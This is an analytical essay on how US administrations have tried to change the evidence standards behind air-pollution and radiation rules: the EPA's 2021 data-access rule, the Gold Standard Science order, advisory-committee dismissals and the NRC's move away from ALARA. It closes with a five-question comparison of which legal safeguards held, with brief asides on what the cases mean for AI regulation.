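A drug company has to prove that its product works, so a stricter standard of evidence keeps more drugs off the market. With pollution, the burden of proof is mostly on the regulator. The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) needs evidence of harm to justify a limit, so a stricter standard can leave more pollution in the air. Over the past decade, American governments have tried to change what counts as evidence of harm from air pollution and low doses of radiation.

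### The 2021 rule on data access

On 6 January 2021, two weeks before President Trump's first term ended, the EPA published *Strengthening Transparency in Pivotal Science*, a rule covering the studies that matter most to a regulation's estimate of how much harm each dose of a pollutant does. The agency had to give "greater consideration" to studies whose data outside experts could reanalyse, and "lesser consideration" to studies where privacy or technical problems prevented this, unless the administrator granted an exemption.

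The argument for the rule was reproducibility. People who have to pay for a regulation can reasonably ask to check the science behind it, and an outsider who has the data can look for errors and see whether the result depends on a debatable assumption. The EPA cited researchers who could get the data and code for only 44% of 204 computational papers in the journal *Science*, all published after it began requiring authors to share them.

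The main objection was that the best studies of pollution and death rely on confidential medical records. In the Six Cities study, published in 1993, Harvard researchers followed about 8,000 adults for 14 to 16 years. After adjusting for smoking and other factors, they found that the death rate was 26% higher in the most polluted city than in the cleanest. They had promised the participants confidentiality, but they later let an independent team reanalyse the data in private. That team confirmed the main results, so other scientists can check a study without publishing its records.

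The final rule accepted this kind of restricted access, unlike the first version from 2018, which would have stopped the EPA from using studies with non-public data. This change answers part of the objection, but the agency conceded that data from older studies might no longer exist in a usable form, and it did not define how much less a discounted study should count.

In a hypothetical example, a study with confidential records finds that a pollutant raises deaths by 6%, and an equally good study with public data finds 2%. If the two count equally, the estimate is 4%. If the confidential study counts only a third as much, the estimate falls to 3%. This cuts the estimated number of deaths from the pollutant by a quarter, although nobody has found a mistake in either study.

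### Why the court struck it down

The EPA first proposed to base the rule on the Clean Air Act and other environmental laws, but it finally relied only on its "housekeeping" authority, a general power to organise its internal affairs. That power covers procedural rules but not substantive ones. The EPA also put the rule into effect immediately, although a substantive rule normally can't take effect for 30 days. The incoming Biden administration could have postponed a rule that had not yet taken effect.

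Three environmental groups sued. On 27 January, the U.S. District Court for the District of Montana (2021) held that the rule was substantive because it bound the EPA to weigh evidence in a particular way. In the judge's words, it "determines outcomes rather than process". The EPA, by then under President Biden, conceded that this left the rule without a legal basis and asked the court to vacate it. The court did so on 1 February, 26 days after the rule was published. The EPA (2021) deleted the rule's text that May. According to Bloomberg Law's *Court Kills Trump ‘Secret Science’ Rule in Win for Biden EPA* (2021), the decision saved the new administration the time an ordinary repeal would have taken.

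The judge treated a rule about how to weigh evidence as a change in the law rather than internal procedure, and that reasoning matters beyond air pollution. But the court did not decide whether discounting confidential data makes sense. An administration that cited the Clean Air Act, waited 30 days and stayed in office to defend the rule might have kept it.

A similar rule for AI could make regulation stricter, because much of the confidential evidence about frontier models supports developers' claims that their models are safe. That includes much of the evidence behind METR's November review of Anthropic. If a regulator discounted this evidence, developers would find it harder to establish those claims.

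### Gold Standard Science

President Trump returned to the subject on 23 May 2025 with an executive order covering all federal agencies, the White House's *Restoring Gold Standard Science* (2025). Its nine criteria are that science should be reproducible, transparent, open about error and uncertainty, collaborative, sceptical of its own assumptions, built around testable hypotheses, subject to unbiased peer review, accepting of negative results and free of conflicts of interest. Agencies must release the data and models behind influential findings where law and privacy allow. They should rely on "highly unlikely and overly precautionary assumptions" only where these are required by law or "otherwise pertinent".

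Few scientists would object to the nine criteria. *Restoring Gold Standard Science executive order directly confronts the reproducibility crisis*, from the free-market think tank CEI, praises the order for addressing a real problem in research. The dispute is mainly about enforcement. Each agency head chooses a senior appointee, usually a political one, to handle alleged violations. The appointee can have scientific information "corrected" and refer staff for discipline without having to consult scientists.

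*Executive Order ‘Restoring Gold Standard Science’* (2025), from FABBS, a federation of behavioural and brain science societies, objects that the order does nothing to prevent political interference before findings are released. The objection is slightly unfair, since the order tells agencies to protect employees who hold alternative scientific opinions. But an employee who complained of interference would have to use a process run by the same appointee.

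The White House also told agencies to review their actions from 20 January 2021 to 20 January 2025, exactly President Biden's term. A concern for reproducibility alone would not explain leaving out earlier years.

The order could affect AI too, because it covers NIST. An official could easily call a scenario in which a model causes a catastrophe "highly unlikely and overly precautionary". Agency heads decide how far the order applies to national security work.

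The White House science office issued guidance in June 2025, and agencies then wrote plans to carry it out. Two later EPA actions fit the order's approach. In December 2025, the agency proposed to stop treating formaldehyde's cancer risk as proportional to the dose, and to nearly double the concentration it considers safe to breathe. In January 2026, it stopped putting a dollar value on the deaths and illnesses avoided by reducing ozone and fine particles, arguing that earlier estimates were falsely precise. Uncertain benefits still matter, but officials can easily overlook them when only the costs appear in dollars. The EPA could have made both changes without the order, so it is hard to tell how much the order mattered.

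### Replacing the advisers

The Clean Air Act requires a committee of seven outside experts, the Clean Air Scientific Advisory Committee, to review the national limits on common pollutants every five years. It must include a physician, a member of the National Academy of Sciences and someone from a state air-pollution agency. If the EPA doesn't follow the committee's advice, it has to explain why. But the EPA's administrator chooses the members, and administrators from both parties have replaced them.

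In October 2018, the EPA disbanded a panel of specialists that was helping the committee review the limit on fine particles, which lodge deep in the lungs. The committee, which by then had mostly new members, said it lacked some of the expertise it needed. Former panel members met on their own a year later and recommended lowering the annual limit from 12 micrograms per cubic metre to between 8 and 10. Most of the committee preferred to keep the limit at 12, and the EPA kept it there in December 2020.

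In March 2021, President Biden's EPA administrator dismissed every member of the agency's Clean Air Scientific Advisory Committee. Most members of the next committee favoured an annual limit on fine particles of 8 to 10 micrograms per cubic metre, and the EPA chose 9 in February 2024. The Trump administration dismissed that committee in January 2025, and in November it asked a federal court to strike down the new limit.

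New studies appeared between 2020 and 2024, so the change of members was not the only reason for the stricter limit. But the disbanded panel had already recommended the same range in 2019, which suggests that the choice of experts mattered a great deal. The law still required administrators to consult a committee after every dismissal, but this gave limited protection because each administrator could choose whom to consult.

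### From a dose to a risk

Radiation regulators usually assume that the risk of cancer is proportional to the dose and that no dose is completely safe. This is the linear no-threshold model. By a common estimate, one sievert, a very large dose, adds about 5 percentage points to a person's chance of dying of cancer:

added risk = 0.05 × dose in sieverts

American rules generally limit the dose that a nuclear plant may give a member of the public to 1 millisievert (a thousandth of a sievert) a year. Under a linear model with no safe threshold, in which each sievert adds 0.05 to the risk of death, that dose adds 0.05 × 0.001 = 0.00005, or 1 in 20,000. If 100,000 people each received it, this model would predict five extra deaths, while a model with a safe threshold above 1 millisievert would predict none.

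No study of these people could show which model is right. About 20,000 of them would die of cancer anyway, and chance could easily move that number by 250 in either direction. Researchers would need to study about 256 million people for the predicted extra deaths (0.00005*N* among *N* people) to exceed twice the standard deviation (2√(0.2 × 0.8 × *N*)). At 100 millisieverts, they would need only about 26,000. Researchers therefore know much more about high doses than low ones, and have to extrapolate from high to low.

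If every dose carries some risk, it makes sense to reduce even legal doses, so the second rule requires operators to keep exposure "as low as reasonably achievable" (ALARA). Suppose 1,000 workers each receive 10 millisieverts a year, well below the American limit of 50 for workers. The model predicts that each year's exposure will eventually cause 0.5 deaths. Extra shielding that halves the dose would prevent 0.25 deaths for every year of use. ALARA requires the operator to install the shielding if the cost is reasonable, while a dose limit alone would not.

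### The order to reconsider both rules

On the day he signed the science order, President Trump signed another about the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses reactors. The White House's *Ordering the Reform of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (2025) tells the NRC to reconsider both the linear model and ALARA because, it says, such models "lack sound scientific basis". It also says that only two of the reactors authorised since 1978 have entered commercial operation, and attributes this to the NRC guarding against remote risks without weighing the drawbacks. The NRC had nine months to propose new rules and 18 months to finish them.

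Critics of the linear model are right that nobody has directly demonstrated harm at very low doses. World Nuclear News' *New approach to very low radiation doses needed, says nuclear industry* (2026) reports that the World Nuclear Association also sees a "double standard", because regulators control planned human-made doses, however small, but not the doses people get from food, the environment and flights.

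The evidence still favours the linear model as a working assumption. The American Nuclear Society's *A closer look at NRC’s proposed rule eliminating ALARA* describes two large studies of radiation workers whose results so far support a linear link between dose and some cancers, even at low doses. Nobody has established a safe threshold. Some sceptics go further and claim that low doses are good for people, but von Hippel (2026) treats this as a fringe theory in *The Trump administration's reckless attack on radiation protection*. In 2021, the NRC rejected three petitions to abandon the linear model.

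The double standard the industry complains about also has a fairly good explanation. Regulators can require shielding at a power plant but can't switch off natural radiation. A dose similar to the natural one carries a familiar risk, but the risk isn't zero. The industry has a better argument about cost, because the money a plant spends to prevent a tiny fraction of a death might save more lives elsewhere.

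The Energy Department acted first, dropping ALARA in January 2026 without a direct replacement, partly to reduce "economic and operational burdens", according to the law firm Pillsbury. The NRC had expected to publish its own proposal in April but published it in July.

The proposal is milder than the order. The American Institute of Physics (AIP) notes that the proposal keeps the linear model, though the White House had called such models unsound. It replaces ALARA with a "graded approach", in which operators take stronger measures as doses approach the limits, but it leaves the limits unchanged. The campaign group Committee to Bridge the Gap (2025) had warned that the order could let the public receive doses 100 to 1,000 times higher than the rules permitted. That hasn't happened, although Pappas (2026), in *How could loosened radiation exposure rules affect public health?*, warns that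 people near nuclear facilities could receive higher doses than they do now.

The NRC argues that the linear model can make protection overly cautious at low doses, and that a graded approach is less subjective. According to Holland & Knight (2026), operators complained that "reasonable" is a matter of opinion and that they had faced unjustified demands. *As Trump boosts nuclear power, regulators seek to eliminate a longstanding radiation safety rule* (McDermott, 2026) quotes the NRC's chairman, Ho Nieh, as saying the agency is "just removing the ambiguity".

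These reasons concern clarity and cost, not new findings about radiation. As long as the NRC accepts the linear model, the 1,000 workers in the example still face a predicted 0.5 deaths a year, and dropping ALARA means deciding that reducing this number is often not worth the effort. That decision is a political redefinition, though a government may legitimately make it.

Public comment on the proposed radiation rule closed on 31 August, according to ASNT's *NRC Moves to Replace ALARA in Radiation Protection Overhaul*. The president's deadline for final rules passed on 23 November. The NRC has finished some of the other rules he ordered, such as one in October on reactor designs that other departments have already authorised, but it does not seem to have published the final radiation rule.

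### Which safeguards worked

American agencies may change their policies, but they have to give reasons. The leading case is *Motor Vehicle Manufacturers Association v. State Farm* (1983). The Reagan administration had cancelled a rule requiring airbags or automatic seat belts in new cars, because it expected carmakers to fit belts that people could detach. The Supreme Court ruled that this was arbitrary, since the agency had not considered requiring airbags alone. Justice Rehnquist, who agreed only in part, wrote that a change of administration is "a perfectly reasonable basis" for reappraising the costs and benefits of a rule.

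In *FCC v. Fox* (2009), the Court explained that an agency doesn't have to prove its new policy is better than the old one, but must give a more detailed justification if the new policy rests on facts that contradict its earlier findings. This is close to Douglas's distinction between letting values influence a decision and letting them replace the evidence.

The duty to give reasons probably helped protect the linear model. If the NRC had announced a safe threshold, it would have had to explain why it disagreed with the worker studies and its own 2021 decision. Because it kept the model and dropped ALARA, it mostly has to defend a judgement about costs. The NRC also explained why it would not simply clarify ALARA, the kind of alternative that the agency in *State Farm* ignored. But the duty is slow to produce results. The replacement rule on airbags and belts began to apply with the 1987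 models, five years later than originally planned.

Notice and comment also did some good. The EPA's two proposals on data access drew nearly a million comments, and the final rule gave less weight to studies that the first proposal would have excluded. The process took 32 months. The science order had no comment period, although agencies normally still need one before changing a regulation in response to the order.

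Mandatory expert review worked less well, because the EPA could replace the experts. Congress also requires the NRC to have an expert committee on reactor safety. The president couldn't abolish it, but he ordered the NRC to cut it to the legal minimum and focus it on "truly novel or noteworthy" licensing issues. Expert review can also do harm when it delays a stricter rule. The EPA took more than two and a half years to reconsider the particle limit after the change of government in 2021. The EPA estimated that the new limit would prevent up to 4,500 early deaths in 2032.

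Fixed terms gave the weakest protection. The NRC's five commissioners serve staggered five-year terms, and by law the president may remove them only for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance. A new president should therefore need two or three years to replace a majority. But in June 2025, three weeks after the nuclear order, President Trump dismissed Commissioner Christopher Hanson without giving any of these reasons. The Supreme Court had already let him remove members of two other federal boards while their lawsuits continued. The remaining commissioners knew they could lose their jobs too.

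Court review was very fast in Montana because the legal defect was plain and the government stopped contesting the case. But court review can also undermine the other safeguards. In both 2021 and 2025, a new administration stopped defending its predecessor's rule and asked a court to strike it down, which is much quicker than repealing it through notice and comment. A court could limit this by deciding for itself whether the rule was unlawful, even if both sides agree that it was.

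According to NIRS, an anti-nuclear group, Congress overturned NRC policies from 1986 and 1990 that treated some radiation doses as too low to regulate.

### Can experts be too well protected?

Each of these safeguards makes it harder to correct a mistake. Experts who have built their careers on a method may be slow to give it up, and they don't bear the consequences of excessive caution. Regulators adopted the linear model in the 1950s. If it greatly overstates the danger of low doses, it may have helped keep nuclear plants from replacing coal plants, whose fine particles kill people. The NRC took about six years to answer the petitions it rejected in 2021, which would have been far too long if the petitioners had been right.

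This is a good argument for making experts answer new evidence promptly, but a weaker one for letting a minister replace them. The new members may be as attached to their views as the old ones, and the minister has a reason to choose people who agree with him. It would be better to have several bodies nominate members, to stagger the members' terms, to publish their disagreements and to set a deadline for answering petitions. The deadline would have to be much shorter for AI, because a five-year review would cover models that nobody uses any more.

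### The five questions for air pollution and radiation

1. **Who can change the bar?** Congress controls the statutes. The EPA's administrator and the NRC's commissioners write the rules and judge the evidence. The president can direct both agencies and, in practice, remove officials who resist.
2. **By what act?** Changing a regulation takes a new rule. An executive order is enough to change how staff handle science, and an administrator can change the advice simply by appointing new advisers.
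3. **How fast?** The EPA needed 32 months to finish its data-access rule and lost it in 26 days. Agencies had 30 days to start following the Gold Standard order. The NRC took about 14 months to propose dropping ALARA.
4. **With what notice and reasons?** Agencies must normally publish a proposed rule, take comments and explain the final version. The president has no such duty before he signs an order, and an administrator can dismiss advisers overnight.
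5. **Subject to what review?** Courts can strike down a rule that lacks legal authority or good reasons. Nobody can enforce the two executive orders in court, though people can challenge the regulations that follow from them. A dismissed commissioner can sue, but may not get the job back.
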